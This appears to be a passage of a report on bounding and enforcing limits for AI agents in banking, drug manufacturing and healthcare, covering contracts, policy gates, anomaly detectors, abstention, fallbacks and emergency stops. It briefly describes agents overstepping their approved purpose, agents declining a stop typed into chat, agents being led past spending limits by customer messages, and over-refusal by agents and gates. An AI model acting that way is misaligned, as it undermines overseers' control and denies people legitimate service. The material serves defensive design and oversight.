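Here M is the set of all courses of events possible with the system in place, A is the set in which the assumptions hold, and G is the set in which the promise is kept. The formula means that whenever the assumptions hold, the promise is kept.

A bridge with a 10-tonne weight limit works the same way. The engineers promise that it will stand as long as no heavier vehicle crosses. If a 12-tonne lorry crosses and the bridge collapses, they haven't broken their promise, because it didn't cover vehicles over the limit.

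This is a serious weakness for a bank. An agent that paid random sums to anyone who wrote in Portuguese would still satisfy a contract that assumed English. The bank therefore also needs some promises with no assumptions attached, such as the limits on amounts and a rule about when to stop. The contract for the refund agent could look like this:

| Entry | Wording | Check |
|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions** | | |
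| Account type | An open personal account with one holder | Status and holder fields in the ledger |
| Language | All the customer's messages are in English | Language-detection software, with unclear cases counted as failures |
| Fee type | An overdraft fee charged in the past 60 days | Ledger code and date |
| Age of data | The fee table is the version now in force, and the balance is under five minutes old | Version number and time of lookup |
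| Tools | Account lookup, document search, payment and handover, each in a version the bank has tested | Version numbers |
| **Promise if all the assumptions hold** | | |
| Decision | The agent follows the fee table in at least 99% of cases | Staff recheck a monthly sample |
| **Promises in all circumstances** | | |
| Amounts | No more than 50 dollars to one customer in any 30 days without approval, up to 500 dollars with prior approval, and never more | Ledger and approval log |
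| Stop and ask | If an assumption fails or the software can't check it, or if the name matches two accounts, the agent pays nothing and passes the case to an employee | Handover log |

Under the entry on amounts, the agent may pay the first of three 35-dollar refunds in one afternoon, but it needs approval for the second, which would bring the total to 70 dollars. The promise about decisions is a percentage because nobody can show that a language model will always be right. If staff recheck 300 random cases and find no errors, the bank can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

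Contracts also show where one component depends on another. The agent needs a current fee table, so the team that runs the document search tool has to promise that the tool returns only the version in force. On 10 March the tool returned February's table. The agent wrongly assumed the table was current, and nothing in the system checked that assumption.

A vaguer entry would not have prevented that refusal. Suppose the contract said only that "the agent uses up-to-date fee information". An engineer might decide that the agent had complied because it had retrieved the table seconds earlier. A lawyer might say the table had gone out of date on 1 March. Both readings fit the wording, so the bank and its examiner could argue about whether anyone had broken the rule.

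An entry can also be precise but test the wrong thing. "The fee table is no more than 90 days old" is easy to check. February's table would probably have passed, but whether the bank has replaced a table matters much more than its age.

Drapeau similarly considers "deviation management" in drug factories too broad to be a use case. It could mean finding and summarising similar past deviations for a human investigator, or working out the probable root cause of a new one. The same model could do both jobs from the same records, but a company would need very different evidence for each.

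### The OCC's pillars and tiers

The OCC's November 2026 framework applies much the same idea without the notation. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that banks may set out a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a bank can test the limit "may refund overdraft fees of up to 50 dollars", whereas "helps customers with fees" describes a general capability. The purpose statement may also list what the system is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, and when it must abstain or refer a case to a person.

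The framework has 16 components, or topics for examiners to consider, in six groups that the OCC calls pillars. National Law Review describes what each pillar covers:

| Pillar | What examiners may consider |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Authorised uses and users, access to data and systems, escalation, and drift beyond the approved scope |
| Risk | The consequences, reversibility and explainability of each output or action |
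| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance and cybersecurity |
| Oversight | The bank's appetite for risk, lines of accountability, and reports to senior managers and the board |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can detect, contain, recover from and put right failures, including those that involve outside agents |
| Assurance | Testing, simulated attacks, independent challenge, audit, documentation and management of vendors |

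The resilience pillar covers systems that keep running while they do the wrong thing. An ordinary payment system often stops when it fails, and staff soon notice, but the refund agent was working normally on 10 March by any measure of uptime. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), after such a failure banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that the repair is complete. The bank would look for every customer the agent had wrongly refused since 1 March, including those who never complained.

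The OCC also sorts uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors for assigning a tier: the consequences of a decision, whether it is reversible, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how explainable the output is, and where the system came from. According to Jones Day, people control the systems in Tier 4, the lowest, and those systems expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1, "Critical", covers partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on consumers or finances. As examples, the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1, and AI-assisted underwriting and agent-initiated customer messages in Tier 2, "High".

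The refund agent is hard to assign to a tier. It pays customers by itself, which suggests Tier 1, and National Law Review names payment agents among the uses that may attract closer attention. But the sums are small and the bank can usually correct a mistake. The framework has no mandatory scoring formula, so two examiners could reasonably choose different tiers. They would have more reason to agree on Tier 1 if the bank let the agent pay 500 dollars without approval. The model would be the same, but Steptoe notes that a change in an agent's authority can materially alter its risk.

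The tier doesn't automatically determine which controls the bank needs. The OCC says only that riskier uses may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, closer human oversight, more rigorous tests and stronger recovery plans. Mayer Brown describes most of the framework's language as permissive. The framework uses "may" even for writing a testable purpose statement.

### Reasonable actions outside the approved purpose

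The OCC tells examiners that they may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result appears reasonable. Suppose a customer tells a bank's AI agent that she was charged twice for using her card abroad. The agent confirms this and refunds one of the 20-dollar fees. An employee would have done the same, but examiners may treat the refund as a control failure because the agent's contract covers only overdraft fees.

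One argument for calling this a failure is that the bank approved the agent based on how it handled overdraft fees and has no comparable evidence about card fees. One correct refund is little evidence that the next hundred will be correct. The payment also shows that nothing prevented the agent from refunding a type of fee that wasn't on its list, and the same gap could let it refund charges that customers owed. Aviation investigators study near misses for a similar reason.

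The objection is that a strict rule penalises harmless and even useful behaviour. For example, a customer in the fee chat might write that a stranger has just emptied her account. An agent that gives her the fraud team's number has gone beyond a purpose limited to fees, but any sensible bank would want it to do so. If examiners criticised every departure, banks might make their agents refuse anything unfamiliar. They might also write purposes so broad that nothing could fall outside them, such as "supports customers' financial needs", which would make the statements impossible to test.

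The bank can answer much of this objection by judging whether a control failed separately from how much the failure matters. Under a roughly similar scheme in US aviation, pilots who report an inadvertent violation within 10 days can often avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about the problem. The bank could likewise record the 20-dollar refund as a breach, find that it did no harm and add card fees to the list after testing them. The OCC's use of "may" allows this.

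Strict limits make most sense for actions that change something, such as making a payment or changing the address on an account. But what an agent says can also do harm, as when Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. Legal 500 reports that the OCC warns about invented statements on fees, rates, account status and policies. The refund agent's purpose statement should therefore limit what the agent may tell customers as well as what it may pay, with an explicit exception for emergencies such as fraud.

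### Annex 22 and generative models

Drug regulators want a much fuller description of a model's purpose than the OCC does. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the July 2025 draft that European regulators wrote with an international group of drug inspectorates, requires companies to describe the data a model will receive, including "all common and rare variations". The draft calls this range the input sample space. Where applicable, the company divides it into subgroups, for example by factory site or type of defect, and must have enough test data for each to draw statistically sound conclusions. An expert in the manufacturing process approves the description before acceptance testing starts. Once the model is in use, the company regularly monitors whether its inputs still fall within the described range, which corresponds to A in a contract.

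The draft's strictest limit is that it covers only models that don't learn during use and always give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should therefore not be used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Companies may use them for less critical work if a qualified person makes sure the outputs are suitable.

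Drapeau thinks the ban may not survive, but he also explains why regulators might want one. A company can use its tests to predict future performance only if the future system is close enough to the one it tested, and a vendor that hosts the model can change it without notice. The draft also suggests considering an "undecided" answer when a model's confidence is very low, but a language model can produce a fluent, high-probability answer that is completely wrong.

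Drapeau also argues that companies can't prove their test cases were absent from a language model's training data, because they can't inspect that data. This goes a little too far, because the draft accepts test data collected after training has finished. A company could therefore use deviation reports written after the model's release. Some of these might closely resemble older published reports, though, which could still make the results look better than they should.

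Many respondents to the consultation, however, said that the guidance should not categorically prohibit specific technologies, according to GMP Publishing. They wanted regulators to consider how critical the process is, what the model is for and how the company controls it. Drapeau adds that drug makers already manage variability in biological tests and in people. Companies train employees, set procedures and monitor their work without requiring them to give the same answer every day. He suggests qualifying a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing whenever any of the three changes.

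Randomness is probably the weakest reason for the ban. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical answers from a large language model, so a company could meet the draft's test of identical outputs with such a model and still be banned from using it. A deterministic model can also make the same mistake every time. A vendor's power to change the model is a better reason, but it doesn't apply to a company that runs a fixed copy on its own computers.

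The FDA has put more weight on human review. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had used AI to create drug specifications, procedures and production records. BioSpace's *Compliance concerns hinder rollout of AI in drug manufacturing* quotes the agency as requiring that "an authorized human representative" review and clear whatever an AI agent produces. This lets companies keep using AI, but it depends on reviewers noticing errors that look plausible. The article also reports that only 9% of more than 400 professionals surveyed said they were using AI in many or most regulated manufacturing applications, or expanding it to that level. The European ban would therefore probably disrupt little current work, although it could shape what companies build next.

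The final text had not appeared by early November 2026. In February the European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected to publish it by the end of the year (EMA, 2026), but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027. The agency is also reconsidering the ban. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the programme for an expert workshop that began on 30 June, includes the questions of how reliably guardrails can contain fabricated data and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If the experts can name such decisions, the final text could exclude generative models from only those decisions.

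### Two failures of unstated assumptions

The deviation classifier shows why the draft has a rule on subgroups. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the case in Pharmaceutical Online but doesn't name the company, a client of his, so outsiders can't check the account. The tool read a description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions and proposed a risk level. It was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site.

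According to Bhandari, the model looked for words it recognized, such as "sterile", and rated a deviation low or medium when it found none. Some of those deviations should have been rated high. Reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of results by site during a periodic review and found that one site had no deviations rated high.

The unstated assumption was that every report came from a site like the one in the training data. The company could have tested this by checking a single field, the site code, before the model processed each report. It has since adopted a similar rule that requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at a site it hasn't been trained on.

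The assumptions behind a widely used sepsis model were harder to see. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to American hospitals, developed the model from the records of three health systems to warn staff about sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

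Researchers measured the AUC of Epic's sepsis prediction model, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

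Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. If so, the model assumed local tuning, and a hospital that switched it on without tuning it did not meet that assumption. But choosing a better threshold could not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Part of the trouble was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, according to the health news site STAT. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alert based on their orders may come too late to help. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that the model had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted its predictions throughout a patient's stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did about as well as chance.

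In 2022, Epic released a revised version that used a different definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. In 2024, the FDA authorised a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, with much clearer limits on its use. Hospitals may use it for patients whom doctors suspect of having sepsis and for whom they have ordered a blood culture. Staff can check each patient's record to see whether the patient meets this requirement.

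The hospital had to compare thousands of predictions with patients' later outcomes to expose the problem with Epic's original model, because no similar check on a single record would have revealed it. A contract can require such a comparison before launch and at regular intervals afterwards, but between comparisons nobody knows for certain that the assumption still holds.

### Whether general-purpose agents can be bounded

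The more tasks a system can do, the longer its list of assumptions becomes. In 1980 the computer scientist John McCarthy illustrated what he called the qualification problem with a boat for crossing a river. The boat works if it has oars, the oars aren't broken and the hull doesn't leak, but someone can always think of another condition. The same problem arises with the language a chat agent receives. For a critical use, Annex 22 would require a description of all the common and rare variations in the input, and nobody could write one that covered everything bank customers might type.

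The bank can still list what the agent may do. The refund agent has four tools, and it can't close an account or approve a loan if it has no tool for either. A list is much less useful for an agent that can browse the internet or write and run its own programs, because an entry such as "may run code" permits an enormous range of actions.

For such agents, a list of permitted targets is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Before June 2026, few people testing an AI model would have thought to forbid it from entering Australia's Medicare system. A short list of permitted websites would have excluded Medicare by default, although the company would still have had to enforce the list.

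Another approach is to test competence instead of listing conditions. Medical boards examine doctors on a sample of topics, then license them to treat patients whose combination of problems was never in the exam. In the summer of 2026, the FDA asked for comments on a "competency-based" framework for medical devices that use generative AI, according to Mondaq's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026). Exams work for doctors partly because people who can explain a disease can usually also recognise it. Drapeau doubts that the same holds for language models. He points out that summarising old deviation reports well does not show that an agent can work out what caused a new deviation.

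The bank will probably have to combine a short list of permitted actions with a rule that the agent passes anything unfamiliar to an employee. If half the customers in the fee chat also mention a lost card or a late salary, though, the agent may hand over so many cases that it saves the bank little work. The bank can then test the most common kinds of request and add them to the list one at a time. The handover rule won't catch failed assumptions that nobody has written down, because the software has nothing to check. To find those, the bank has to compare the agent's results across branches, fee types and groups of customers, as the drug company did when it finally looked at its deviations site by site.

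## How operating limits are enforced while a system runs

The contract for the bank's refund agent lets it pay one customer up to 50 dollars in any 30 days without approval, but the contract alone doesn't stop the agent from paying 60. The bank can instruct the language model to respect the limit or build the limit into the software around the model, but only the software limit still works when the model makes a mistake.

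### Instructions and enforced limits

A bank can put "Never refund more than 50 dollars without approval" in the agent's system instructions, and the model will usually comply. But the model processes that instruction together with the customer's messages and any retrieved documents, and all of this text affects what it does. A customer who insists, even sincerely, that a manager has already agreed to 60 dollars might cause the model to issue that refund.

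If the payment software rejects every unapproved refund above 50 dollars, such a refund fails whatever the model writes. The software works like the speed limiter that EU law requires in heavy lorries, which keeps the engine from pushing them past 90 km/h, whereas an instruction in the prompt works like a speed-limit sign. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, notes that a prompt can ask an agent to respect a budget but does not restrict the payment itself. Rhodes and Kang accept that hostile text may mislead the model, and aim to limit what a misled model can do.

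Clear instructions still reduce the number of payments the software has to reject, and they make the agent less likely to promise a customer money she won't get. But to prove to an examiner that a limit holds, the bank has to show what happens when the agent tries to exceed it.

### Restricted permissions

The simplest external limit is to withhold a tool. Tools that only look things up usually need fewer restrictions than tools that change or send something. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) sorts the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. It classes 44 as harmless lookups of the user's own data and 24 as tools that write something or act on the outside world. The remaining tool fetches web pages, but it can also leak private data to an outsider through the address it requests.

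The researchers let their agent use the 44 lookup tools freely, on the grounds that reading does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. A bank couldn't copy that rule directly, because its agent can reach many customers' accounts and opening the wrong one may breach privacy even if the agent does nothing else.

A list of permitted tools is also an imprecise limit, because harm often depends on how the agent uses a tool. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer systems, gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero switches the program off. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent him money last week. The agent needs one tool to list past payments and another to send money, but a list that permits both would let it send any amount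 to anyone.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) distinguishes controls on individual actions from sandboxing, which runs an agent in a closed-off environment. A sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but it wouldn't stop the refund agent from paying the wrong customer with a tool it is allowed to use. Many agents lack even this protection. In the projects that *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined, 17% ran commands directly on the host computer with no isolation, 45% only ran them as a separate process, and 31% used containers, which also restrict access to files and networks.

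### A policy gate before each payment

A policy gate is software that checks a proposed action against written rules before the action takes effect. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of last week's 35-dollar overdraft fee, and the agent proposes to pay it. The gate could work as follows:

1. It intercepts the proposal. The agent has no credentials for moving money, so it can't go around the gate.
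2. It looks up the account, the fee and any earlier refunds in the bank's ledger.
3. It checks that the account is open, that the bank charged this fee to this account in the past 60 days, and that the agent used the fee table now in force.
4. It adds the 35 dollars to the customer's other refunds from the past 30 days and compares the total with the 50-dollar limit.
5. It allows the payment, blocks it or holds it for an employee's approval.
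6. It records the decision and releases the payment only if the decision was to allow it.

The first refund passes every check, but the gate would hold a second one that afternoon for approval. The third step would also have stopped the refund to the wrong Maria Lopez, because the bank had never charged the fee to her account.

The gate has to take its facts from the bank's records, not from the conversation. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) illustrates this with a shopping agent. A customer tells the agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday," and the agent tries to send her a marketing email. The gate blocks it because only the shop's opt-in system can record consent. Similarly, the bank's gate should look for a manager's approval in the approval log, whatever the customer says.

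A bank with several policies also has to decide how to combine them. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' payments, runs eight checks in a fixed order, including checks on the amount, the recipient and the daily, weekly and monthly totals. But it approves a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it, so the most permissive policy prevails. If a bank added a temporary 500-dollar policy to compensate customers after an outage and forgot to remove it, that policy would continue to override the normal limit.

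A gate that checks only payments would not have caught the wrongful refusal on 10 March, since the agent never proposed a payment. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for rules that can cover this case. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the surroundings or the end of a task. The enforcement can stop the agent, ask a person, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider. The bank could write a rule that runs when the agent is about to end a chat, checks whether the agent used an outdated fee table, and passes the case to an employee if so.

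### Tests of policy gates

Researchers have tested several of these systems, with impressive results on the cases they chose. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a gate that allows, blocks or holds each tool call. AgentSpec applies rules its developers wrote by hand. Kahani and colleagues built C-Trace, which checks compliance with four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law: consent, a declared purpose, collecting no more data than necessary, and deletion on request.

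| System | Unsafe test cases | Result | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 48 curated attacks | Blocked all 48 | Wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 ordinary calls |
| AgentSpec, programming agent | 750 risky instructions | Detected over 90% of risky programs | 58 of the 333 programs it flagged were harmless |
| AgentSpec, household robot | 250 hazardous tasks | Stopped every hazardous action | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
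| AgentSpec, self-driving car | 8 traffic-law scenarios | Complied in all 8 | Not measured |
| C-Trace, perfect data labels | 400 attack dialogues in each of four settings | No attack succeeded | No false alarms |
| C-Trace, 10% labelling errors | The same dialogues | Up to 12% of attacks succeeded | False alarms in up to 16% of ordinary dialogues |

The delay from enforcing limits is small enough to ignore in a chat, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to reply. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, and Uchibeke measured 53 milliseconds for a different gate.

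The perfect scores are weaker evidence of how well a gate would protect a real bank. A curated test includes only attacks that someone has thought of, and the people who write them often know which ones the gate should catch. Real attackers can also watch what the gate blocks and try something else. Kahani and colleagues fixed their attack messages in advance, so no attacker in the test adapted to the monitor. They describe the result with perfect labels as a check of the system's logic and "not a real-world deployment guarantee".

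The test also used only 48 attacks, and they weren't a random sample of the attacks the bank would face. Even if they had been, blocking all 48 would show only, with 95% confidence, that the gate misses no more than about 6% of attacks. The 1.2% false alarm rate is low, but if a bank's agent made 10,000 calls a day, 120 of them would be wrongly flagged. The rate at a bank might be quite different, because the 500 ordinary calls in the test were mostly routine work such as querying databases and reading files.

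The difference between the two C-Trace rows is more informative than either perfect score. C-Trace has to label the personal data in each message before it can apply its rules, and labelling errors caused enforcement errors. When the researchers made it overlook half the labels, up to 60% of one type of attack succeeded. A bank considering a gate should therefore measure how accurately the software reads customers' messages. Checks on ledger fields, such as the amount of a refund, avoid much of this problem.

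### Why a gate needs memory

Suppose a gate checks only that each refund is no more than 50 dollars. An agent could pay the same customer 49 dollars twenty times in a day, 980 dollars in total, and every payment would pass. With a cap of 100 dollars per account per day, the gate would stop the third refund, because the first two total 98 dollars. The bank's 30-day limit is stricter and would stop the second.

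Sometimes the gate has to track the order of events as well as the totals. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes an agent that reads records from a database and then updates a project on an outside website. Each action is acceptable alone, but in that order they could move confidential data out of the company, so the gate blocks the update. Handling consent and deletion requests also requires a record of earlier events. In Kahani and colleagues' tests, a commercial-grade filter that examined each message separately let through nearly all the attacks that relied on invented consent.

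Tracking past payments introduces a timing problem. Suppose a customer has already received 49 dollars today and requests another 49 in each of two chat windows at once. The gate checks both requests before either payment goes out. Each time it calculates a total of 98 dollars and allows the payment, so she receives 147 dollars despite the 100-dollar cap.

Peng sent 256 competing transfers against a budget that had room for 50. Gates that checked the budget first and paid afterwards let through 79 to 81 on average. Versions that kept the budget from changing between the check and the payment let through exactly 50. The tests used scripted transfers with no language model, but the error comes from the software around the agent, so a better model wouldn't fix it.

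An employee's approval can go out of date in the same way if another payment uses up the allowance while she is deciding. The gate can check the allowance again after she approves a refund, but it may then have to reject that refund. It can instead reserve the money when it sends her the request. In one of Peng's tests, every pending approval became invalid when the software relied on a second check, and none did when it reserved the money.

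Caps also stop legitimate actions. *APEX* (2026) reports that an agent's total spending fell by 27.3% in tests of a daily limit, but only 52.8% of its requests succeeded, mainly because the others would have exceeded the budget. If the bank held excess refunds for approval instead of blocking them, a customer with three valid claims would only have to wait. A cap has no effect unless it is turned on, so the company system described in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) turns on new spending rules by default. In one pattern, it warns users at 90% of their allowance and blocks them at 100%.

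### Detecting unfamiliar requests

A gate checks only the facts it has fields for, so it may miss that a request is unlike any the bank tested, such as a customer asking for a refund on behalf of a relative who has died. Banks can add a detector that compares each request with earlier ones and flags those that look unusual.

Suppose the agent receives 10,000 requests and 1% of them, or 100, fall outside its limits. The detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the requests it should flag, and it raises a false alarm for 3% of the others:

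| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the limits | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Within the limits | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 392 | 9,608 | 10,000 |

Fewer than one in four flagged requests are outside the limits, even though the detector sounds very accurate. If an employee spends three minutes on each, reviewing all 392 flagged requests takes almost 20 hours. If only 0.1% of all requests were outside the limits, about 1 in 33 flagged requests would be outside the limits.

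*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Agent-Sentry, a real detector with roughly similar figures. It learns which sequences of actions are normal from an agent's past runs. In two sets of tests, it reportedly stopped 94.3% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and let through 95.1% of harmless runs. At these rates, the bank would catch 94 of the 100 requests outside the limits and get about 485 false alarms.

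The bank can control false alarms more easily than misses. It can set the false-alarm rate at about 3% by scoring several thousand ordinary requests for how unusual they are and placing the threshold so that 3% score above it. It needs examples of requests outside the limits to measure sensitivity, and it won't have examples of the kinds nobody has thought of. For limits the bank has already written down, such as the language of the chat, a direct check is more reliable and uses fewer resources.

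### Abstention and conformal prediction

A request can look ordinary and still be hard to decide. The system should then abstain, passing the case to a person instead of deciding it. A simple rule is to abstain whenever the model's confidence is below a threshold, but a model's confidence often doesn't match its accuracy. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting the threshold from past mistakes.

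Suppose a model estimates the probability p(y | x) that the right decision y for a request x is "refund" or "refuse". The bank chooses an error rate α, such as 5%, and takes the following steps:

1. Staff work out the correct decision for n past requests that the model wasn't trained on, say 999.
2. For each request, the software subtracts the probability the model gave to the correct decision from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
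3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. Here that is the 950th. Call this score q.
4. For a new request, it keeps every decision that is plausible by the same standard:

C(x) = {y : 1 − p(y | x) ≤ q}

The agent acts if C(x) contains exactly one decision and otherwise abstains. For example, if q is 0.8, C(x) includes every decision with a probability of at least 20%. If "refund" has a probability of 90% and "refuse" has 10%, C(x) contains only "refund", so the agent proposes the payment. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, C(x) contains both decisions, so an employee decides.

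The method guarantees that the set contains the correct decision Y with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will abstain more often. It assumes exchangeability, which roughly means that the new request comes from the same source as the 999 old ones and could have appeared anywhere among them. The bank broke this assumption when it changed its fee table on 1 March. Staff had judged the old requests by February's rules, so the guarantee no longer applied, and the calculation would not have shown the problem.

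The guarantee also limits errors as a share of all requests, including those on which the agent abstains. If the agent acts on only half of them, up to 10% of its actions could be wrong even though the overall error rate is 5%. Under the bank's contract, the agent must follow the fee table in at least 99% of cases, so the bank would need a much smaller α and would have to accept more abstentions.

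In 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues used this method with robots controlled by a language model. The robot asked a person for help when more than one next step remained plausible. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) cites that work to support seeking human help when confidence is low. Commercial use may be less advanced. Wang says his company's product for governing agents follows a similar idea but doesn't implement the full method.

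### Simplex and the problem of a safe fallback

Once a limit or detector stops the agent, something has to happen to the customer's request. Aviation engineers have studied a similar problem under the name runtime assurance, which means letting a complex system operate while a simpler one stands ready to take over. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

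- a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify
- a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers have verified
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge

The monitor uses a set of recoverable states, R, from which the simple controller can still keep the aircraft safe. It leaves the complex controller in charge only if the aircraft will remain in R until the next check, whatever the complex controller does. If the monitor switched controllers only once the aircraft was in danger, the simple controller might be unable to save it.

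Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controls used new software, while its backup was based on the control laws of the older 747. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have had a system that applies the same idea to the pilot. It continually calculates whether the aircraft can still pull up in time, and takes control at the last moment if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

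For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a short program that reads the ledger, pays any refund the fee table clearly allows and sends everything else to an employee. Its ability to converse would be limited, but the bank could test every rule in it. It would still need its own reliable source for the fee table.

Simplex works best when engineers can specify exactly which states are safe. Paying no refund is fairly safe for the bank, but other banking systems have no similarly safe default. If a bank's fraud detector fails, blocking every card payment could leave customers unable to buy food or medicine, while approving every payment would invite fraud. A reasonable fallback would be fixed rules that allow small purchases and hold large transfers for checking. Some customers would still suffer, so the bank should decide in advance which harm it would rather risk.

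Stopping can be more dangerous in a hospital, where a patient who depends on a drug infusion may die if the pump switches off. Too high a dose can also kill. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, an insulin pump that the FDA approved in 2016, adjusts the dose automatically using a glucose sensor. If the sensor data stop, the pump first delivers insulin at a fixed rate. If the problem continues, it returns to the rate the patient and doctor programmed beforehand. That rate can't respond to changes in blood sugar, but for many patients it is safer than no insulin.

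A sudden change of control can itself cause harm. In Wang and colleagues' driving tests, a rule written by a language model stopped the car abruptly whenever it detected an obstacle within five metres. The researchers' own rule adjusted the following distance and slowed the car smoothly. Handing control to a person can be just as abrupt. The autopilot on Air France flight 447 disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, whose flight had been normal moments before, misunderstood what was happening.

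The bank also needs enough staff to take over from the agent. If the agent answers thousands of chats a day and the bank has kept three employees for difficult cases, sending them every chat creates a backlog within an hour. The bank could practise by switching the agent off for an afternoon and measuring how long customers wait.

### Emergency stops

An emergency stop lets someone halt a system at once, without first working out what has gone wrong. It shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The agent might not follow an instruction to "stop making payments" typed into the chat, but it can't make them once someone cancels its permission to use the payment tool.

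The bank must also decide what happens to unfinished work. If someone stops the agent after it sends a payment but before it records the payment, the next agent or employee may pay the customer again. The payment software therefore needs to recognise repeated requests, and staff need a list of everything that was in progress when the stop took effect. A bank could also have several stops, such as one for refunds above 50 dollars and one for all the agent's actions, so that staff aren't afraid to step in when only some actions need stopping.

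EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have a similar control, called "kill functionality", that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It has to work quickly because it can't undo trades that have already taken place.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 because of ordinary automated trading software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later described the events in detail, which makes the case a useful test of these controls.

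Knight had updated the software that sent customers' orders to the stock market, but a technician failed to install the new version on one of eight servers. The new version reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, which the eighth server still had. That function was supposed to divide a large order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. But years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, so the server kept sending orders. While processing 212 customer orders, it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

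Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. A gate with a running total would have blocked the orders once the position reached the limit, without anyone having to understand the fault.

Knight also missed early signs of the fault. Before the market opened, its systems sent 97 internal emails that mentioned an error connected with the old function, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't act on them. After trading began, employees tried to diagnose the problem while the system was still running. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the old fault to those servers. Stopping the system immediately would have cost Knight far less, but it had no adequate written procedure for such an incident.

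The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. The market access rule requires brokers that connect to a stock exchange to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the total past preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes. The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. In 2013, Knight became the first company the SEC penalised under the rule, and paid 12 million dollars.

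The rule was in force when Knight failed, and it required much the same control that would have contained the loss. It also didn't prevent a failure at Goldman Sachs in August 2013, when a configuration error sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to the market. The SEC fined the bank $7 million under the same rule. A legal duty to have a control helps only if the control covers every route to the market and someone tests that it works.

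Knight's case is simpler than the refund agent's in that the number and value of its orders were enough to show that something was wrong. An agent that wrongly refuses refunds or gives customers misleading advice could stay below every numerical limit for months.

### Rules that resist machine checking

A general objection to policy gates is that many of the most important rules in regulated industries use words such as "fair", "misleading" and "suitable", which software can't reduce to a database field. A bank that installs a gate will therefore enforce the rules that are easy to check and may neglect the rest. Its dashboard will show that the agent complied with every rule in the gate, and managers may conclude that the agent treated customers well.

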